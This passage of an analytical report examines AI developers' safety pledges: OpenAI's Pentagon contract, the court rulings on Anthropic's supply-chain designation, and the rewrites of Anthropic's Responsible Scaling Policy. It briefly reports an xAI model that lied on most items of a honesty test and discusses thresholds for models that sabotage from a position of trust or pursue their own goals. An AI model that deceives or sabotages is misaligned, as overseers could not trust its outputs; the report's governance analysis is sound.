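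Still, some of the anger was about the pledge. Tech Policy Press found it perplexing that OpenAI was announcing two limits that seemed identical to those that had just caused Anthropic's deal to collapse. One obvious explanation was that OpenAI's versions were weaker. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, told its employees to assume that it had "caved and framed it as not caving", quoted in City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. Leo Gao, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, called the restrictions "window dressing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was not a neutral judge, described OpenAI's approach as "safety theater" (Fortune (2026)).

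These critics accused OpenAI of claiming more than it had obtained, which is close to the false signalling that people punished in the hypocrisy experiments. Some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and report back. That request is the clearest sign that the lack of verification was itself a concern, because people who opposed all military work would have had little reason to ask for a legal review.

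Most app users probably did not follow the argument about contract law. Uninstalls rose another 8% on 3 March, the day after OpenAI announced better terms. One day of data is weak evidence, but the increase is consistent with people objecting to the deal itself. Claude's rise continued even though Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause in the same week, so users were not consistently punishing companies for unreliable safety promises.

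OpenAI would probably still have faced a backlash if it had signed the same contract without announcing any limits. It would have avoided the accusation that the limits were for show, but people worried about surveillance would have had even less reassurance, and Altman's earlier support for Anthropic would have looked worse. OpenAI made the backlash worse by rushing and by boasting that it had more guardrails than Anthropic, both of which it could have avoided more easily.

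### What became of OpenAI's limits

OpenAI restated its three limits in a set of national security principles on 8 July and said it supported legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In September, more than six months after OpenAI announced its limits, a freedom-of-information lawsuit produced documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a system with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Outsiders had needed the lawsuit to learn of the request, which does not show what OpenAI delivered but makes Tillipman's question about the safety stack harder to dismiss. Udinmwen (2026), in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, described the contract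 language as disputed.

### Anthropic's penalty for keeping its limits

Anthropic faced a different kind of backlash, from a government that objected to the company keeping a limit. Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that one designation was "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly defending its limits, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk if it "manipulates" a product's design or operation, whatever its motives, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation.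 The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

OpenAI's defence of its pledge also rests on technical restrictions. If the ruling stands, enforcing them against the Pentagon's wishes might expose OpenAI to the same designation as Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes a 20 October brief in which seventeen former officials argued that no company could keep a commitment to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.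 The government opposed the request on 18 November, and two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

Keeping the limits also won Anthropic customers. The company said Claude sign-ups set a new record every day during the week of the dispute. Its overall gain or loss is hard to estimate because the designation also affects contractors who might otherwise have bought Claude.

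The two rulings have different implications for whether Anthropic should have kept quiet. Lin found that its public statements were a "substantial motivating factor" in the government's decision, so a company that held the same limits in private might have lost little more than its contract. The Washington judges relied on what Anthropic had built into Claude, which would have been the same if the company had kept quiet.

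## A pledge withdrawn: Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise on 24 February 2026, three days before the American government acted against it for keeping limits on military use. Since September 2023 it had said it would stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Anthropic says it withdrew the promise before reaching the capabilities most likely to force a pause. The anger that followed was therefore about the public withdrawal of a pledge rather than the discovery of a breach.

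### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy covered only catastrophes that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it, such as those causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs.

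| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic must have in place |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program | Nothing |
| ASL-2 (Claude 2, in 2023) | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves, and training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Makes catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks do, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided | Security that terrorists and criminals are unlikely to beat, and no release until expert testers fail to get seriously dangerous help |
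| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic wrote that this scheme committed it to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

To avoid overshooting a threshold, Anthropic planned to test models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in technique. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that point were 600 units, for example, the warning would come at 100, and a model that just escaped it at 99 would be tested again at 396, well below 600. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training. If it then judged the danger to be close, it would not resume until it had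 defined the next level and met that level's security requirements.

The pledge was weakest at ASL-4, a standard that Anthropic had promised to meet but had not written and did not know how to meet. Anthropic guessed that it would need security good enough to make theft prohibitively costly for a state, even one with help from many Anthropic employees and from the model itself. It would also need evidence that the model would not try to undermine its safeguards. In announcing the policy, Anthropic said that this might depend on "unsolved research problems".

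Anthropic did try to limit the danger of doing so. It called the commitments its "current best guess" and said its board could change them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had set up to hold it accountable. It also promised to define ASL-4, including the tests for it, before training any ASL-3 model.

### How the escape clause widened

The first version had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a situation where a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent the catastrophe. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

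Under the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company no longer needed a rogue state or an emergency to lower its safeguards. It could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger, so the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

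This was much more likely, since it required only one careless competitor. But Anthropic put the new clause in a footnote. The policy's opening sentence still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with the same words. Anyone who read only the first page would have thought the promise was firmer than it was.

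With the second version, Anthropic also published a review of the pledge's first year, which appears in its log of updates (Anthropic, 2026). The company admitted four lapses and judged that they posed minimal risk. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because no available technique could measure such a margin with confidence. The new version doubled the interval between routine tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. The lapses were small, but the one involving the margin shows that Anthropic could not check part of its own pledge even with full access to its models.

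### The dispute over the next level

Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 came due in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons, so it applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, pointed out that Anthropic had not kept its promise to define ASL-4 before the release.

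A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. It did, but only at a high level, and it still lacked the detailed "warning sign" tests that the original promise had also covered.

Anthropic had dropped the promise on 31 March, less than two months before it was due. In the changelog now attached to the policy, Anthropic states this and explains that dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into levels. The summary on its log of updates described the March changes as minor and mentioned only the new commitment that replaced the promise. At the time, Lovely found the removal discussed only in a marked-up copy of the policy that readers could download from the same page. Then, about a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated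 insiders.

So Anthropic complied with the policy in force that day and would have passed a strict audit, but someone who had relied on the 2023 text would still have had reason to feel misled. Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic could not change the policy at will, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose each change and the board had to approve it. That is a reply to a charge of carelessness, but everyone in the process except the Trust belonged to the company that a pause would have hurt, and the Trust had only a right to be consulted.

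The episode seems to have caused little trouble outside specialist circles, but it showed, nine months in advance, how Anthropic would handle a promise that had become inconvenient.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was a complete rewrite that removed the company's commitment to pause whenever it could not keep its own models' risks acceptable. Anthropic split the old promises into a list of what it would do regardless of what its competitors did and a list of what it thought every leading developer should do. It said it could not unilaterally commit to the second list.

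| If a model could... | Anthropic will, regardless of rivals... | Every leading developer should make a strong argument that... |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| help expert-backed teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats | the same is true even of well-resourced teams |
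| carry out sabotage from a position of trust, such as inside an AI company | report on the model's abilities and how the company monitors it | the model will not do so in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | run ambitious security projects, record and analyse all critical development work, and publish the results | the same is true even of teams backed by powerful states, and of the developer's own staff |

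For the second and fourth rows, the industry list would probably require security at about Level 4 on the research institute RAND's scale, enough to stop theft by most states. Under its old policy, Anthropic had expected to need similar security itself.

Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, but that it will grade its own progress and try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Each report must state how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify the danger.

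This routine came to include the reasoning behind the old escape clause. If Anthropic believes AI systems like its own pose a high risk but goes ahead partly because rivals would do so anyway, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to warn the public. The board and the Trust must approve that report. Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions.

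Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both for models at that very high level of capability. It will wait for a strong safety case if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up. It will also wait if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor at that level can make such a case and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one company is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. The promises also don't apply when Anthropic doesn't know how safe its rivals are, and it admits it will often lack that information.

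Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy's default has changed. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. Both versions, as written, depend on competitors, but only the old one kept the strong safeguards in place when evidence about competitors was poor.

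Anthropic released four more versions by July. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it to, and later that month it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its promises do not cover. Anthropic used its freedom to pause in late November, when it said it had put off the early training of its next model until January. The July edition also promised the full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, while other staff would see lightly edited copies.

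Anthropic also redefined the threshold for automated research twice, in April and July, and wrote that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The remaining promises depend on this threshold.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

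In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) also described three problems that made each other worse. The first was uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are released before the results arrive.

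The next problem was political, because governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had hoped that when models crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments to act, but ambiguous evidence was unlikely to do so. The highest safeguards might also be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement that its top level of security, Level 5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

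Anthropic said it could have escaped its pledge by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply. Withdrawing the pledge openly was more honest, because loose definitions would have kept it only in name and few outsiders could have told the difference.

The company also claimed successes for the old policy. It had built better filters against requests for help with weapons because it needed to meet ASL-3. Within months of the policy's announcement, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same ideas.

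### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it at much greater length the day it was released. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. He had been urging the change since February 2025 and took significant responsibility for it. He said he was pleased with it rather than resigned to it.

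In his view, these policies were meant to give staff a reason to finish safety work on time, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. None of that needed an unbreakable promise, and the policies were never meant to make one careful company stop while others raced ahead. METR's original proposal and his own primer had both suggested an escape clause for this situation.

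Karnofsky argued mainly that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 goal of protecting Claude against misuse by would-be weapon makers needed help from many teams with other priorities, and he doubted that Anthropic would have managed it without the policy. The goals beyond ASL-3 did not give staff the same sense of urgency. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to make the company secure against states in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be much the same. Staff could gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope.

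The promise also distorted how the company judged its own models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause, at enormous cost and, he thought, with little benefit to the public. He described feeling heavy pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous ability or that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think anyone had made an unreasonable judgment.

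On 10 February, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on sabotage even though it had judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

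Critics had argued that a pause would at least serve as a warning. Karnofsky expected that, while the evidence remained ambiguous, a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and hire, and that nobody would regulate. He compared AI development to a race in which the leader is the most credible person to propose a draw. He accepted that a unilateral pause might be right in some future situation, but did not believe anyone could describe that situation well enough in advance to promise a pause.

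He also explained why Anthropic had not waited until the promise was about to require a pause. Dropping it at the last moment, he said, would have taught other companies that they could discard such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He thought a planned revision, with reasons given, would be less damaging.

### What the critics said

Many AI safety specialists thought Anthropic was rewriting history. One longtime critic recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. They had presented it as a firm commitment, unlike the vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward. These are one person's recollections of private conversations, but the company's own documents support them. The phrase "public commitment" stayed at the front of the policy until the policy was replaced. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to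 get the impression that the policy was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Critics also said that people had relied on the promise when deciding where to work, and that it had shaped how the field spent its effort. In 2023 some specialists wanted to campaign for immediate limits on AI development. Others preferred to build tests for dangerous capabilities and persuade companies to adopt if-then commitments, hoping that laws would follow. A large share of the field's money and talent went to the second approach. Critics argued that if the companies were never going to keep those commitments, the first group had been right and the field had lost years.

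Karnofsky replied that calls for an immediate pause had made even less political progress. He was also surprised by how few people could say who had promised them what, and which decisions they had based on it. His challenge is reasonable, since most of the complaints were general. But people may be reluctant to explain their career choices in public, and they could rely on a promise at the top of a company's safety policy without any individual repeating it to them.

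The most damaging objection was that if Anthropic's leaders could change the policy once they no longer thought a pause was wise, they had only ever promised to pause if they still wanted to when the time came. If they had meant to pause only if others did too, they could have written that in the first sentence. Karnofsky answered that the revision had taken a year of hard work, so the company could not simply change the policy at any time, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. Both points may be true, but people outside the company would have needed to know them in 2023, when they were deciding how much weight to give the promise.

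Removing the penalty relieves any pressure on staff to find that a model is below the threshold. Letting an independent body decide whether the model had crossed it would also relieve that pressure, and would have let Anthropic keep its promise. Karnofsky thought outside review was promising but too experimental to rely on yet, because few organisations had both the expertise and enough distance from Anthropic. For now, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision.

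Other critics asked why, if safety was a problem for the whole industry, Anthropic was not campaigning much harder for regulation. Karnofsky had written that society could not leave safety to the companies, and several readers wanted Anthropic to say so loudly and often, rather than treat the political climate as beyond its influence. Some also noted that Anthropic's leaders stood to become very rich if the company kept growing. Defenders answered that Anthropic makes the case for regulation when it publishes risk assessments and describes the safeguards the whole industry needs. Anthropic has since called more openly for a slowdown.

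### Is it better to admit it?

Williams and Freund wrote their assessment for GovAI, a research group on AI governance, though the views are their own. Their first reaction was rather negative, and they became more favourable as they studied the details. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options once it could not meet its own standard:

- It could actually pause, and by its own reasoning lose ground to less careful companies.
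- It could keep the promise and then use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot.
- It could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else in return.

They preferred the last, because honesty about constraints seemed better than a promise the company would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and that no other leading developer explained in such a structured way why it was going ahead.

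They still listed serious drawbacks. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulatory action, but Anthropic will not face the same reaction if it admits in a report that a model is high-risk and defends releasing it anyway. So Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. They were less worried about this than others were, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also feared that other companies would weaken their commitments too, without publishing similar reports. And they thought Anthropic could have made more unilateral promises, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for the goals in its Roadmap.

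The argument for candour is persuasive about February 2026, but it barely covers the years before. Anthropic could have moved the escape clause out of the footnote in October 2024, or corrected employees who described the policy as binding. Either would have lowered expectations while the company was still far from the higher thresholds. By 2026 it could delay disappointing people but could no longer avoid it.

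In the experiments on hypocrisy, people forgave those who condemned a wrong and admitted committing it, which is a point in favour of Anthropic's openness. But they were harsher on speakers who said that a moral rule does not always apply. Version 3.0 has elements of both, since Anthropic still says that the strict safeguards are right for the industry but also that it need not adopt them alone. Readers can take this as an admission or an excuse, depending on whether they are friendly or hostile to the company.

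### What the withdrawal cost

The withdrawal damaged Anthropic's standing among AI safety specialists. Williams and Freund reported that some people had lost trust in the company's commitments and might now doubt the new ones. The anger lasted, and the "MisAnthropic" statement revived the charge nine months later, though some of its backers had never wanted a pause. The July 2026 index's reviewers condemned the retreat from pausing but still gave Anthropic their best grade.

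Customers showed no sign of minding. Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store four days after the announcement, because of the Pentagon dispute. The surge suggests that few ordinary users had heard of the promise, or that they cared more about surveillance and weapons, but it would also have hidden any modest loss of customers caused by the withdrawal.

There is little evidence of how staff reacted. Karnofsky described a fair amount of discussion inside Anthropic about whether a Roadmap without the threat of delay would motivate people as strongly. No published figures link resignations to the change, and nobody has publicly attributed to it departures comparable to those from OpenAI's safety teams. Anthropic had no share price to show how investors reacted. They may have welcomed the change, since a promise to stop selling better models puts their investment at risk.

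Regulators had little to enforce. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking the old promise might have raised questions about misleading the public, but announcing its withdrawal in advance gave regulators much weaker grounds to act.

The greater harm may be to other companies' promises. By July, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. They faced the same competition and might have done so anyway, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's example influenced them. But a company that now promises to pause will have more trouble convincing people, even if it is sincere.

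Anthropic had better reason in 2023 to promise ASL-3 safeguards than to promise those for higher levels. By its own account, the ASL-3 promise led it to build protections it might not otherwise have had, and it delivered most of what it had promised at that level. It had a reasonable chance of doing so from the start. Its chance of meeting the higher levels alone was always much worse, and probably too low to justify a firm promise. Anthropic could have promised only the ASL-3 safeguards and recommended the rest, which is roughly what it did in version 3.0. It might then have avoided most of the anger, though other developers might not have copied a policy that committed Anthropic to so much less.

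## How wording, conditions and outside checks change the risk

In 2023, Anthropic promised to meet safety standards that it did not yet know how to meet. It could have waited to say anything publicly until it had results to show, promised only what its rivals would match, or let outsiders decide when it had to stop. Anyone who wants a reform but cannot yet prove compliance has roughly the same options and can combine them.

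### Announcing an aim before meeting it

The main argument for speaking early is that talk can change conduct. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, argue that public ideals can drive improvement even if a company does not fully live up to them. They reject the usual view that any gap between a company's words and its actions is a problem to eliminate. For example, a chief executive who announces a recycling target gives the factory manager a reason to ask for new equipment and gives critics a statement to quote.

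Some corporate responsibility professionals agree. In Lisa Koep's interviews with people in the field in Britain, Ireland and the United States, one executive called public statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing. These professionals have an interest in believing that their statements matter, but Anthropic's experience gives their view some support. The company says its early promise led it to build better protections against requests for help with weapons.

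Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, later gave a more cautious account. They start from the philosopher John Austin's distinction between what someone does by speaking and the effect on listeners. A priest marries a couple just by saying the words. A company that announces a sustainability policy makes a promise at once, but delivery depends on what staff, suppliers and critics do afterwards. The work may cost more than expected or conflict with other goals, and outsiders may struggle to observe it. The paper explains how talk might improve conduct but does not estimate how often it does.

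*For Corporate Hypocrisy* (Fairfax, 2025) goes further and defends hypocrisy itself. Fairfax, a law professor, argues that when a company claims a virtue it lacks, critics can expose the gap, and the embarrassment pushes the company to tell the truth or change its behaviour. Critics would have much less to use against a company that openly admitted it didn't care.

Her examples had mixed results. The drug company AbbVie belonged to several advocacy groups that supported voting restrictions, and left them after investors complained that its membership contradicted its statements on voting rights. Starbucks had backed Black Lives Matter while forbidding staff to wear clothing that supported it, and reversed the ban after an outcry. AT&T had spoken up for voting rights while donating to legislators who sponsored restrictive voting laws. It explained the donations by saying that it would sometimes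 support politicians it did not fully agree with, but it did not promise to stop donating.

We can't tell from the companies that responded how many others ignored the charge. Fairfax accepts that exposure guarantees nothing, since critics may lack the money or motive to investigate. She also says that specific statements are easier to verify and so more useful for getting at the truth. Many safety pledges are too vague or too hard to check to help in this way. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power was specific, but critics could use it only after insiders talked.

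Fairfax describes a benefit to society that depends on the backlash a company wants to avoid. If nobody minded hypocrisy, hypocrites would have little reason to improve. A leader who cares mainly about the reform might accept the risk of backlash, but the risk is serious for a company that relies on the goodwill of its staff.

In *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, Lauriano, Reinecke and Etter (2022) studied employees of a cosmetics company that had won sustainability awards. The company's high ambitions raised its employees' moral expectations, and they disagreed about whether its shortcomings were hypocritical. The researchers attribute the disagreement to different kinds of moral judgement, some based on consequences and others on duty. Even a highly committed company can therefore be accused of hypocrisy. But this was a case study of one company, so it can't show how the same employees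 would have felt if the company had set no such ambitions.

In an experiment reported in *Not Walking the Talk*, Andrassy, Burke and Stern found that people worked harder at first when an employer's mission statement stressed social and environmental impact than when it stressed shareholder value. Later decisions that traded impact against profit could hurt the company with the idealistic mission. In *Hypocritical organizations*, Babu, De Roeck and Raineri (2020) linked perceived hypocrisy to employees contributing less to their company's social responsibility programme. Breaking a pledge may therefore discourage the employees whose help the company needs to keep later pledges.

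*Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical article, suggests that if managers keep repeating ideals that the company's practices contradict, employees notice the tension and eventually disengage. The article recommends a more "agonistic" style, one that makes room for disagreement. At an AI developer, this might mean letting safety staff openly dispute the company's account of its progress.

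### Keeping quiet

Some companies keep quiet even about good things they have already done. For years, IKEA has used wood from certified forests without saying so on the box or in the catalogue, according to an LSE blog post by the management researchers Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis.

Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, studied companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which recognises leaders in sustainability. They searched company reports, press releases and regulatory disclosures from 1999 to 2014 for mentions of membership. The share of members that publicised it rose from 15% to 78% as the index became better known. But companies that had recently had an oil spill, environmental lawsuit or similar problem were more likely to keep their membership quiet. The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices publicised its membership throughout 14 consecutive years in the index, except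 for a two-year period when it faced a lawsuit over a new campus in an environmentally sensitive area.

Carlos and Lewis conclude that these companies feared accusations of hypocrisy. The pattern fits that explanation, though a company in a lawsuit may also say less on its lawyers' advice. The study shows what companies did to avoid criticism, but not whether critics would have punished them for speaking.

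The companies had outside recognition of a real achievement, so they were in a stronger position than a company with an unverified pledge. Some still kept quiet about it, presumably because being in the index would not address a complaint about an oil spill. An AI developer with a good cybersecurity audit could face a similar problem if its critics were angry about military contracts.

A company's silence also harms others. In the LSE post, Carlos and Lewis explain that good practices spread partly because companies compare themselves with one another, so a company that hides its practices puts less pressure on others to copy them. Anthropic's 2023 policy illustrates the benefit of speaking publicly, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Fairfax adds that a silent company reveals nothing about its conduct and gives critics no statements to hold it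 to. She cites a 2022 report in which a quarter of 1,200 companies that had spoken publicly about the climate said they would no longer publicise their emissions targets.

Fairfax thinks any company that speaks about social issues will eventually contradict itself, so she treats silence as the real alternative to hypocrisy. That seems too pessimistic, because a company can say what it has done and what it has not managed to do, and the experiments on hypocrisy suggest that people are fairly forgiving of such admissions.

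For the company itself, saying nothing often carries little risk. In the six experiments in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, consumers failed to distinguish information a marketer had deliberately withheld from information that was missing for other reasons. Even when they noticed that it was deliberate, they tended to assume the best. This fits the lack of press coverage when hundreds of companies let their emissions targets disappear. But professional critics are less charitable than shoppers. Large AI developers also can no longer stay completely silent, because California requires them to publish a safety framework.

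### Putting conditions on a promise

A company that speaks publicly can limit what it commits to. AI Lab Watch advises companies to distinguish their plans from binding commitments. Binding commitments can also have different conditions, and a headline such as "Company vows to pause" could describe any of the invented examples below.

| Type of pledge | Example | If nobody knows what rivals are doing | What would break it |
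|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "We aim to be able to pause safely by 2028." | The company keeps working towards it | Nothing definite, though abandoning the effort would look bad |
| Promise conditional on rivals | "We will pause once every leading developer has shown that it will too." | The company may carry on | Carrying on after rivals have given that assurance |
| Promise with an escape clause | "We will pause unless a rival is moving ahead without safeguards." | The company must pause | Carrying on without evidence about a rival |

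With perfect information, the conditional promise and the promise with an escape clause would require much the same conduct. Suppose a company has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of cooperating. All four would cooperate only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so the company would be free to carry on in the other 59% of cases under either pledge. If it knew nothing about its rivals, however, the conditional promise would never take effect and the promise with an escape clause always would. Companies often know little about their rivals' safeguards, so the choice between these wordings matters a great deal.

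People can take a condition into account only if they hear about it. Finnish and German voters made allowances for parties whose coalition partners stood in the way, but the researchers had shown them a table of the obstacles. A company should therefore state the condition in the same sentence as the promise, not in a footnote, where Anthropic put its escape clause in 2024. It should also say what evidence would satisfy the condition, who will judge that evidence, and what it will do if the evidence is missing. If it later relies on the condition, it should say so at the time.

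A company may get less credit for a pledge with honest conditions than for an absolute one. *Being Dishonest About Dishonesty* reports five studies with 3,080 participants, who gave more credit to someone who said lying was never acceptable, and then lied, than to someone who said it was sometimes acceptable and behaved accordingly. They took the absolute statement as a sign of good character. This finding may not apply to conditional safety pledges, because saying "lying is sometimes okay" weakens a moral rule, while a company that says "we will pause if our rivals do" can still support the ideal and explain why it cannot achieve it alone. Someone would need to test whether people see the difference.

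Conditions that a company reveals only after its promise becomes inconvenient are much harder to defend. Gallagher describes one case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. That exception may be reasonable, but readers of the framework needed to know about it before the release.

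Gallagher also describes a dispute over when Google had to run new safety evaluations. Google had promised them whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When Gallagher's organisation asked about new evaluations, Google first said the existing ones still applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. It later added that it had run further tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. There would have been less to dispute if the framework had defined how large an increase counted as "material".

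### What an outside auditor can settle

An auditor with enough access can confirm private facts about a company, such as who can copy a model's weights. Outside testers can also look for dangerous abilities, though finding none does not prove that the model has none.

People can learn little about safety from even an honest audit if the standard is weak. Gallagher cites the separate document Anthropic wrote to comply with California's law. She says it sorts risks into tiers without tying them to binding safeguards, so Anthropic would probably pass an audit against it. The public would learn much less from that than from an audit against the company's more detailed voluntary policy. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on these issues, so she is not a neutral judge of the document, but the general point holds for any audit.

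In the United States, a non-profit board supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules that auditors apply, rather than the companies being audited. Gallagher favours something similar for AI and cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Under it, the government would decide what results it wanted and license private bodies to compete over how to achieve them. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards now. He may be right about the technical details, but some useful rules do not depend on those details, such as requiring a company to publish its definitions before applying them.

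An auditor also needs somebody to act on the findings. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She warned that evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise" without measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix the problems, and clear responsibilities.

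Outside checks also change how sure a company must be of keeping a pledge before it can expect to gain from making one. In the earlier example, a company gains 10 points by keeping a pledge and loses 30 by breaking it, so it needs to be 75% sure of delivering if every breach comes to light. If half of breaches stay hidden and people believe the company delivered, it loses 10 points on average when it fails (half of 30, minus half of 10), and needs to be only 50% sure. If fewer than a quarter of breaches come to light, the company gains on average from pledging even if it is certain to fail.

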